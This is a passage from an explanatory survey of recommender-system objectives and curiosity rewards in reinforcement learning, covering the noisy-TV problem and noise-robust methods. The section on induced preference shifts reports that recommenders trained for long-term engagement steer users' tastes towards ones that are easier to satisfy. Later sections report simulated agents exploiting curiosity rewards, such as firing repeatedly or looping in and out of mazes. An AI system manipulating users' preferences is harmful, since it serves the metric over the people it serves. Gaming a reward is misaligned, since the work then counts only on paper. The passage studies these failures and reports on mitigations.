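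Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with an exploring policy, which begins by showing one item of each type. After every choice, the exploring policy updates its estimate of the probability that the user is an enthusiast, and it switches to showing only popular items if that probability falls below its starting value. They calculate the results for the limiting case in which enthusiasts are extremely rare. With a discount factor of 0, meaning that the platform cares only about the current round, exploring lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. At 0.9, engagement falls by 1.2% and utility rises by 51.1%, and at 0.999 the figures are 0.011% and 53.7%. A patient platform that maximises engagement therefore provides about a third less utility than it could, for almost no extra engagement. As the discount factor approaches 1, the exploring policy approaches the best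 possible result on both measures.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the model's assumptions. As enthusiasts become rarer in the model, their taste for niche items becomes correspondingly stronger, so nearly all the extra utility goes to a tiny group with very large gains. Such strong tastes are also very easy to detect. An enthusiast almost never turns down a niche item, so a single refusal is enough to classify a user as a non-enthusiast, and these other users see only about 1.1 mixed rounds on average. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a recommender that had no advance information about tastes. It showed mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then showed only the type the user had chosen more often. When strong niche tastes were rare and the platform was patient, this recommender also increased utility considerably while losing little engagement.

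A recommender could narrow the gap by recording how long people spend on an item as well as whether they choose it, since a simple count doesn't distinguish mild interest from passion. However, people also spend longer on an item when it is moreish.

### Changing the user to suit the feed

Both models keep the user's preferences fixed. If preferences can change, a recommender that plans ahead can also raise its score by steering users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which this happens. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and users mostly chose items close to it. Over time, their preferences drifted towards those they expected the feed to serve well. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them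 easier to engage.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of choices. It moved users' preferences away from where they started and into the same region. A "myopic" recommender, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. To judge the results, Carroll and colleagues calculated how much users would have valued the chosen items under the preferences they started with, and under those they would have developed with a feed of random items.

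| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its items had slightly negative value under users' initial preferences. The penalty adds the other two valuations to the training objective with equal weight, so the recommender scores badly if its items appeal only to tastes it has induced. With the penalty, the sum of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that improvement is expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to maximise this sum, but users' preferences also stayed closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a platform might disagree.

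Real platforms can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model of users learned from their past choices. The penalised recommender still satisfied users' true preferences far better than the unpenalised one, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36, although the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17. They deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it shows that the incentive to manipulate users can exist, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

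The penalty can also discourage good changes. If a series of accurate articles gets a reader interested in local politics, the penalty counts against that induced shift too, unless random posts would have had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that a recommender shouldn't try to keep preferences static.

### Whether to trust what people say instead

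Platforms could respond by optimising for stated preferences. An experiment on Twitter found that these differ from engagement in practice, not only in theory. But it isn't obvious that the reflective system is always right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences underneath. They argue that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and disapproves of it the next morning has held two opinions, and the second isn't automatically the true one. *The econ within or the econ above* defends corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together.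 If Infante and colleagues are right, the net values in Kleinberg's model are only the reflective system's opinion of the session.

People also ask for things that they then don't use. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. In their model, people choose whichever option has the highest

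choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where enrichment is the option's real value to them and λ is the weight they give it. Take a user with λ at 0.4 and three options: a documentary (enrichment 10, temptation 0), a good sitcom (5 and 6) and scrolling on another app (1 and 8). Their scores are 4, 5.6 and 5.2. If the service recommends only the documentary, the user goes off to scroll and gets an enrichment of 1. Recommending the sitcom gets them 5. Anwar and colleagues also allow temptation to influence ratings, though less than it influences choices, so asking people afterwards doesn't fully remove it.

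Stated preferences are more reliable for some questions than for others. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 551 cases in which members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate a film they hadn't seen and later rated it. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained. On old films with many ratings, the algorithms did at least as well as the members. This is good evidence that people know something about their tastes that their data don't show, but members left 98.8% of the site's prompts unanswered, and the later ratings were themselves stated opinions.

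More general questions can be less useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* found that people's broad priorities for AI answers matched how they judged broad qualities, but on average had almost no relation to measurable features of the text they rewarded. Requests about length did track how much weight they gave to length. People may also give answers that make them look good. To reduce that temptation, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young adults to design a good news feed for a fictional person.

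Revealed preference is the better guide when its errors are small and the alternative is scarce or noisy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, address the more common case in which a platform combines several imperfect signals. If content producers don't game the signals, the best weight for each is proportional to

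value-faithfulness / variance

where value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behaviour is on an item the user values more, and variance is the noise in predicting it. Suppose a thumbs-up is three times as faithful as a click but, because people rarely give one, its prediction has nine times the variance. It should then get only a third of the click's weight.

Milli and colleagues applied their method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The weights they chose to maximise user value also reduced misinformation and favoured better websites, although neither aim was part of their definition of value. This is encouraging, but their theory doesn't guarantee this result, because a reader who believes the sedatives story may well be glad, on reflection, to have seen it, and would say so in a survey.

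## Simulated agents: how curiosity rewards get stuck on noise

An agent rewarded for surprise can waste most of its time on unpredictable noise, a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. This can happen even in a simulated maze, where there are no user clicks to misinterpret and no deliberately misleading information. The earliest curiosity rewards had this flaw, and their inventor noticed it almost immediately.

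### From boredom to the noisy television

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent with two parts. A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, and a controller chooses the agent's actions. The controller gets a reward whenever the model predicts wrongly. Because the model learns from its errors, a situation should earn less reward each time it recurs, until the controller gets "bored" and turns to something the model can't yet predict. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990.

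A second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), pointed out that where the environment is random, the model's predictions stay wrong, so the controller keeps collecting reward although the model can't improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error, an early form of learning progress. In an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random, an agent with this reward reduced its model's errors on the predictable reactions up to ten times as fast as random search did. Schmidhuber didn't test an agent rewarded for errors, so his claim that it would be drawn to noise remained an argument without measurements.

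The television appears later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which describes an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise. An agent that stays in the dark has the opposite problem, since it can predict everything. By 2018, the noisy-TV problem was a common thought experiment, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran it as an actual experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

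### Predicting the next image

The simplest curiosity reward uses a model that takes the current image and the agent's action and predicts the next image, pixel by pixel:

reward = ‖predicted next image − actual next image‖²

The bars and the square mean squaring each pixel's error and adding up the results. This sum is a form of surprisal, because a bigger error means the model gave the actual image a lower probability. The reward should fade as the model learns how the world responds to the agent's actions.

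Suppose the agent can see a screen of 100 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random in every frame. The model's best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the reward stays at 100 × 0.5² = 25 per frame. A new room might give a reward of 50 on the first visit and half as much on each later one. The agent would earn less than 100 in total from the room, however often it went back, but it can earn 100 from the screen in four frames.

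Any randomness in view has this effect, even if it has nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Each leaf's position is nearly impossible to predict, so the agent would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely.

### Predicting only what the agent can influence

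Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the leaves from the prediction problem. Their method trains two networks together:

1. An inverse model looks at two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to summarise each image as a list of numbers, its features, written φ.
2. A forward model takes the features of the current image and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next image.

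The reward is the forward model's error, where η is a constant that sets the scale:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next image) − actual φ(next image)‖²

Leaves don't help the inverse model predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't favor features that represent them. The reward then fades as the forward model learns the consequences of the agent's actions. But Burda and colleagues note that features learned this way can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. A car driven by someone else, for example, matters to the agent and should be in the features, but may be left out.

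Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest about 270 steps away by the best route. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent with learned features still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels solved the task without the noise but did much worse with it.

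In this test, however, nothing the agent did affected the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one whose channel the agent changes with a remote control. If pressing a button changes the channel, a change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed it. Keeping the picture in the features therefore helps the inverse model identify the agent's action, but the forward model still can't predict the next picture. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) lists training features that are robust to noise as an open problem.

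### A television in the maze

The large-scale study covered 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games, such as Breakout, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. The reward was again the error in predicting the features of the next image, and the study compared several kinds of features. Agents using the features of Pathak and colleagues outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors.

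Random play is easy to beat, but some of these agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score itself. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

Burda and colleagues used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn left, turn right or do nothing, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, whether the curiosity reward used learned or random features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. The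 study generally averaged three runs per setting, which is enough to show that the effect exists but not to measure it precisely.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found the same behaviour without adding a television. Their agents explored randomly generated mazes and could fire a weapon as one of their standard actions. An agent trained with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward learned to stand and fire until it ran out of ammunition, because firing kept changing the picture. When there was no goal to find, this agent scored 72 on a measure of how much of the maze it covered, while an agent without any curiosity reward scored 191. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell as it got better at earning its reward, which no longer came from exploring.

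### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, stopped trying to predict what happens next. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. For any image, this target network outputs a list of numbers that has no meaning but is always the same for the same image. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images that the agent has seen:

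reward = ‖predictor's output − target network's output‖²

The error is small for images like those the predictor trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it. RND therefore rewards novelty, while the two earlier methods reward surprise. An agent watching a coin can't predict the next flip, but it soon becomes familiar with the sight of heads and tails, so RND's reward fades.

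Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too weak or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Exploration should reward only the first. RND removes errors caused by randomness, because its target network gives each image one fixed output. It also removes errors caused by a weak model, because designers can choose a predictor architecture that can represent the target network.

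"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compared an RND agent with two others on six Atari games known for being hard to explore. One was rewarded for its errors in predicting features of the next image, and the other had no curiosity reward. All three agents received the game score as a reward.

| Game | RND | Next-image prediction | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
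| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image did worse than an agent with no curiosity reward. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary no model could predict whether one more step would take the agent across. The prediction error there stayed high, so the agent kept earning reward for crossing, as it would for watching a noisy television. With RND, the reward for crossing soon faded because both rooms became familiar.

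RND remains in use, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still calls it a strong exploration method. But its reward fades only if the agent runs out of new things to look at. An RND agent would soon stop getting much reward from a television with ten channels, but not from one with an endless supply of channels, even if every picture were ordinary. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs from a large collection. The photographs trapped agents using either RND or the method of Pathak and colleagues.

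How well prediction error measures novelty depends on how far the predictor generalises. If it generalises too little, each new photograph counts as novel, and if it generalises too much, even a room the agent has never entered produces hardly any error. Burda and colleagues considered the second problem and took their digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training avoids it. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) finds that it does occur, and attributes it to target networks whose outputs vary too little in the ways that are hard for a predictor to copy.

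### Unpredictable without being random

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can also get stuck in an environment without any randomness. If a screen displays the digits of π in order, a small network will never learn to predict the next digit, so the reward never fades. An agent can also get stuck when it can't see what it needs to make a prediction. If a door opens only when a lever in another room is down, and the agent has no memory of the lever, the door will seem to open at random.

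Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard formula from statistics to show why the agent can't tell these cases apart:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error due to randomness in the world. Bias is the error that a model of this kind would make on average however often it was retrained, for example because it is too simple. Variance is the error due to the particular data the model has seen, and more experience reduces it. A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error. It therefore gets the same reward from a room with an error of 10 that is all variance as from a screen with an error of 10 that is all noise.

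Savinov and colleagues may have seen a case of this. They removed the firing action to test whether it was the whole problem. The curious agent still scored only 87 for coverage, against 217 for the agent without curiosity. In the videos, it tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that a small movement changes the view most when the agent is next to a wall, which makes the next image harder to predict. The wall isn't random, so an agent with a better model would presumably have learned to predict these views, and its curiosity reward for staying there would have faded.

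### When every frame is new

An agent can try to avoid these problems by counting its visits to each state instead of making predictions. A typical count bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in the current state. After 100 visits to a room, the bonus is 0.1.

This works if the agent can recognise the room. If the state is the image on its screen, a frame of static is almost certainly new, so n is 1 and the bonus is 1 every time. Pathak and colleagues shrank their images to 42 by 42 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10⁵³¹ possible images, so an agent watching static would almost never see a repeat. Ordinary scenes have a milder version of the problem, because a slight change of view produces a new image, and most states in a visually rich game occur at most once. Researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which credit an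 unseen image with some visits if it resembles earlier ones. This helps with static only if the model treats different frames of static as similar.

Counting positions instead of images avoids the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which half the cells show new random pixels each time, although the agent's movements are fully predictable. Because there are only 900 positions, a bonus based on position shrinks as fast in the noisy half as in the other half. For this reason, the study tests RND separately on positions and on images. But a designer who supplies the position has already told the agent which part of its observations matters. An agent that counted only positions would also miss other changes, such as a safe being opened in a room it had already visited.

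### Why curiosity works in so many games

Curious agents played most of the Atari games better than chance despite noise. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because game designers lay out new scenes and challenges in an order that guides players through the game. An agent that looks for new scenes will then make progress even if it isn't told what counts as progress.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which a curiosity-driven agent has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive. The Mario agents of Pathak and colleagues crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward for doing so, because dying would have kept them from seeing much of the game. They could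 not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 precisely timed key presses to jump. With far more training, the agents in the large-scale study discovered 11 levels.

Keys and doors have the same effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs to pick up keys to see new rooms. RND agents that never received the score as a reward still reached 6,700 points in their best games, more than the average human player's 4,753. They didn't keep scoring this high, because once they had handled an object often enough, they had no reason to handle it again.

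A curious agent can find novelty without making progress when a game's design doesn't link the two. In Ice Hockey and Atlantis, curious agents scored lower than random ones. In Pong, rallies kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents that had collected all the points they had learned to get began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because they had rarely experienced such dangerous moments. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut. The RND agents seldom did this, because opening a door gave them an immediate reward.

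An agent's score can rise while it is stuck on noise. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent trained only on Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded at times it couldn't predict. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. When the researchers changed the reward to discount noise, the agent explored more of the maze but scored worse.

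## Simulated agents: rewards designed to ignore noise

Subtracting an estimate of the noise from its curiosity reward got the Bank Heist agent out of its loop. Other researchers have tried to account for the noise after it occurs, or to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. All these methods are meant to isolate the part of the error that more experience would remove.

### Subtracting the noise

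An ordinary curiosity model outputs one guess for each pixel of the next image. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a second output, σ², which estimates how much the pixel will vary around that guess. For each pixel, training minimises

loss = error² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × log σ²

A large σ² shrinks the first term, which excuses a big error, but it also raises the second term, so the network can't excuse everything. With λ at 1, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The curiosity reward is then

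reward = average over pixels of (error² − η × σ²)

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. On a screen of random black and white pixels, the squared error settles at 0.25 per pixel. Once the network has learned that σ² is 0.25 too, the reward with η at 1 is zero. In an unexplored room the error is large, and if the network generalises sensibly its noise estimate is still small, so the agent earns a reward for going in.

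Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in grid mazes of four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for raw prediction errors visited far fewer states when this action was available, while the corrected agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, the corrected agent coped with the random photographs that trapped RND and Pathak and colleagues' method. Without the photographs, those two methods did better than the corrected agent, because it still predicted raw pixels.

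The main weakness is that the network fits σ² to whatever errors it makes. If its errors on something learnable are still large, it may count them as noise, and the agent will stop exploring it too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove noise cleanly, and that noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where a curious agent should go. The settings also varied, with λ at 0.1 and η at 1 in the mazes but λ at 1 and η at 2 in Mario and Space Invaders.

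The estimate also takes time to learn. Hou and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair took about 400 training steps to fall to zero, and until then an agent would have preferred the random pairs.

### Making sense of an outcome in hindsight

A gambler who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss. Afterwards, though, the gambler can work out that the die showed some other number, and the loss then follows from the rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't do this. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, therefore reward an agent for outcomes that its model can't explain even in hindsight. Their method uses three networks:

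1. A generator looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers, Z, that should represent the part due to chance.
2. A reconstructor receives the situation, the action and Z, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
3. A critic estimates how strongly Z depends on the situation and the action.

The reward adds two terms:

reward = reconstruction error / λ + dependence of Z on the situation and action

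Without the second term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into Z, making reconstruction perfect everywhere and leaving the agent nothing to be curious about. Training minimises both terms, which keeps anything predictable out of Z, so the reconstructor has to learn it. All of a frame of static can go into Z, because its pixels don't depend on anything the agent saw or did. This works even if the agent holds the remote control, since pressing the button makes a new picture appear but doesn't determine which one.

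Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a small enough λ, the reward is never smaller than the divergence between the real dynamics and the learned model. The reward also falls to zero once the networks have learned everything they can, provided they can represent the truth.

They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts learned features of future images. In a maze where doing nothing covered the view with random pixels, the original agent kept choosing to do nothing. The hindsight version explored as well as it had without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with some actions repeated at random, the original agent stopped making progress almost immediately when it had only its curiosity reward, while the hindsight version discovered most of the rooms. Without the random repeats, the two performed equally well.

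These results come from three runs per setting, and a broader test on ten hard Atari games used only one run per setting. Jarrett and colleagues also report much higher scores in Bank Heist, but they used the score to measure exploration, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that the score in this game can rise while exploration falls. The method needs two more networks than ordinary curiosity, and all the networks have to keep learning while the agent changes what it looks at.

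### Rewarding a fall in error

The simplest form of Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward compares the model's error on an observation before and after training on it:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error should get no reward from static, but it can get some if its model partly memorises the frame it has just seen. Suppose that, after a frame of 100 random black or white pixels, the update moves each prediction from 0.5 to 0.55 if the pixel was white and to 0.45 if it was black. The squared error on that frame falls from 25 to 20.25, so the agent receives a reward of 4.75, even though the expected error on the next frame rises from 25 to 25.25.

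Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), avoids this by measuring the current error on an observation that the model hasn't yet trained on. A dynamics model predicts the next image. A second network, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

reward = expected log of the old error − log of the current error

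The procedure repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the software stores the new transition and the log of the dynamics model's error on it. The errors go into a queue of fixed length.
2. Once the queue is full, the software calculates the reward. Until then the reward is zero.
3. After a set number of actions, both networks update. The dynamics model trains on the stored transitions. The error model trains on the queue, so it learns how large the errors were before this update.

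If the error in similar situations used to be 50 and is now 25, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it was 25 and still is, the reward is zero on average. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 also earns 0.69, so refining a prediction that was already good can be as rewarding as a big discovery. First visits are also a problem, because the error model has no earlier errors from that place and has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too low, the formula gives a negative reward for entering a new room.

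Hou and colleagues use an error model to estimate the average error. Keeping the old dynamics model and running it again on the new observation would be simpler, but they object that the old model might happen to predict that particular outcome well, making the reward negative even though the agent had learned something.

They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more informative observations always earn more. What they prove is weaker:

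reward ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant. They also prove that, under a further condition on the model, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. With c at 1, an observation with a gain of 1 could earn 5 while another with a gain of 2 earned 3, and both would satisfy the inequality. Nor does the inequality prevent a nearly uninformative observation from earning a large reward. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed noise, and Hou and colleagues say it is hard to analyse what happens otherwise. The case for LPM therefore rests mostly on its experiments.

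One was a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 states to visit. Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times in each of three versions of the maze. LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, with 1,434 when the middle room had a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when idling replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, the best method was EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from those already visited in the same episode. EDT visited 1,276 states, compared with about 1,269 for LPM, a figure inferred from LPM's overall average of 1,348. LPM apparently did better with the noisy wall than without it, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

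Hou and colleagues also tested a car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measuring the share it visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, a novelty bonus based on a learned distance | 89.2% | 32.5% |
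| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Pathak and colleagues' learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but LPM ranked only fifth without noise. The method closest to it under noise trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. When the agent sees static, all the models should settle on the same average prediction, so the disagreement disappears. Training several models takes more computation than training LPM's two networks. With five runs per method, the gap between 67% and 61% is small compared with LPM's standard deviation of about 15 points.

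LPM scored best in four of six Atari games, whose noisy versions again showed random photographs when the agent idled. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method in the clean version of Space Invaders, fell to zero with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million for comparable scores. Its curiosity reward shrank until the agent entered a new area, then rose sharply, so the difficulty with first visits didn't stop it from exploring in this game.

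### Predicting the error that will remain

Training on one observation can also make a model better or worse at predicting others. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore starts from a more ambitious reward, the total fall in error across every transition the agent has ever met. Recalculating that total after each step would be far too slow, because the history keeps growing. But the calculation simplifies if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Suppose the error on one transition falls from 10 to 6, then to 3 and finally to 2. The improvements are 4, 3 and 1, and they add up to 8, which is just the first error minus the last. Each visit can therefore earn

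reward = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step:

1. The world model predicts an observation, and the software records the error.
2. The model trains on that observation, and the software measures the error again.
3. The critic learns to predict this second error from the situation and the action.
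4. The agent's reward is the first error minus the critic's updated estimate.

This would be Schmidhuber's original reward for errors if the estimate were always zero, and the one-step learning progress described above if the estimate were the second error. The critic instead combines what it has learned from many visits and from similar situations. It also tends to correct itself when it underestimates the noise somewhere, because the agent keeps going back and supplies more data.

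The test used the half-random grid of 30 by 30 cells. In the learnable half, each cell has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, similar to those of its neighbours. The agent starts in the random half, next to the boundary. The world model receives a cell's row and column and predicts its pattern. *Curiosity-Critic* compared the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. An untrained model has an error of about 7.

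| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Time spent there late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| RND on images | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND on positions | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
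| True noise level supplied | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The neural critic came close to the version given the true noise level. It brought the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on positions and 34,400 for one-step progress. The memorisation problem seems to have been small here. The critic learns from errors measured just after training on the same observation, but its estimate for the random half was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400.

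However, the final advantage over random moves was only about a fifth. Random moves work well in this grid because the learnable half is next to the starting point and nothing blocks the way. *Curiosity-Critic* notes that they would work much less well in a maze with obstacles, and that one-step progress might not always do worse than random moves.

The result for visit counts is harder to explain. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes it to time wasted on random cells, but the counting agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random walker did, and still ended with more than twice the error. The critic with separate estimates did well despite spending only 32% of its late training in that half. The time spent in each half evidently doesn't fully explain the error, and it doesn't show how evenly the agent covers the cells within that half.

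The critic also has a built-in bias against slow learning. Its training target is the error after one update, which may be far from the error at the end of training. If a difficult skill improves only slightly with each update, the errors before and after an update are nearly equal, and the agent may treat the skill as noise. A grid of fixed patterns doesn't test this. The critic also receives the agent's exact position, so the grid doesn't test whether the critic could work from images alone.

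### Learning progress without retraining

Learning-progress rewards normally require a model that keeps retraining while the agent explores, which takes a lot of compute. Large sequence models can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. In June 2026, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* examined whether such a model could supply the reward directly. One proposed reward measures how much worse the model predicts everything after an observation when that observation is hidden from its input.

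For the coin that lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, the first flip has an information gain of 0.53 bits. Seeing the first flip improves the prediction of the second by 0.32 bits on average. Over a long series of later flips, the total improvement approaches 0.53 bits, so the reward approaches the true information gain.

This works because the first flip helps predict later flips only by revealing something about the coin. The study proves that these rewards work when each result depends on the chosen action and the unknown facts but not on the previous result. Many scientific experiments have this form. In controlled tests, agents trained with these rewards learned to collect data optimally.

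A maze is different, because what the agent sees next depends on where it is now. Similarly, the current position of a randomly drifting balloon helps to predict its position a second later, even for an observer who already knows everything about how balloons drift. This help would be included in the reward as if it were learning. The study proves that longer exploration doesn't remove this surplus reward, and that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment of this kind. Skipping the observations just after the hidden one would reduce the surplus, but removing it completely takes an infinitely long gap followed by an infinitely long series of observations.

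One-step learning progress also requires the model to learn from an observation and then predict that observation again as if it hadn't yet happened, which an in-context learner generally can't do. Even the positive results assume a model that makes ideal Bayesian predictions after training on environments like the one where it will be used.

### When the learnable material is useless

A reward that ignored noise perfectly could still lead an agent to keep learning things that don't help with its task. If the television in the maze plays a thousand hours of quiz shows in a fixed order, an agent with a good enough model can keep improving its predictions for a long time without getting any closer to the exit. Lidayan and colleagues observe that information gain guides an agent well when everything there is to learn helps with the task, but can distract it when much of it is irrelevant.

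Potential-based shaping is a way to stop such distractions from changing what counts as the best behaviour. The designer gives every state s a number, its potential φ(s), and adds a bonus to the task reward:

bonus = γ × φ(next state) − φ(current state)

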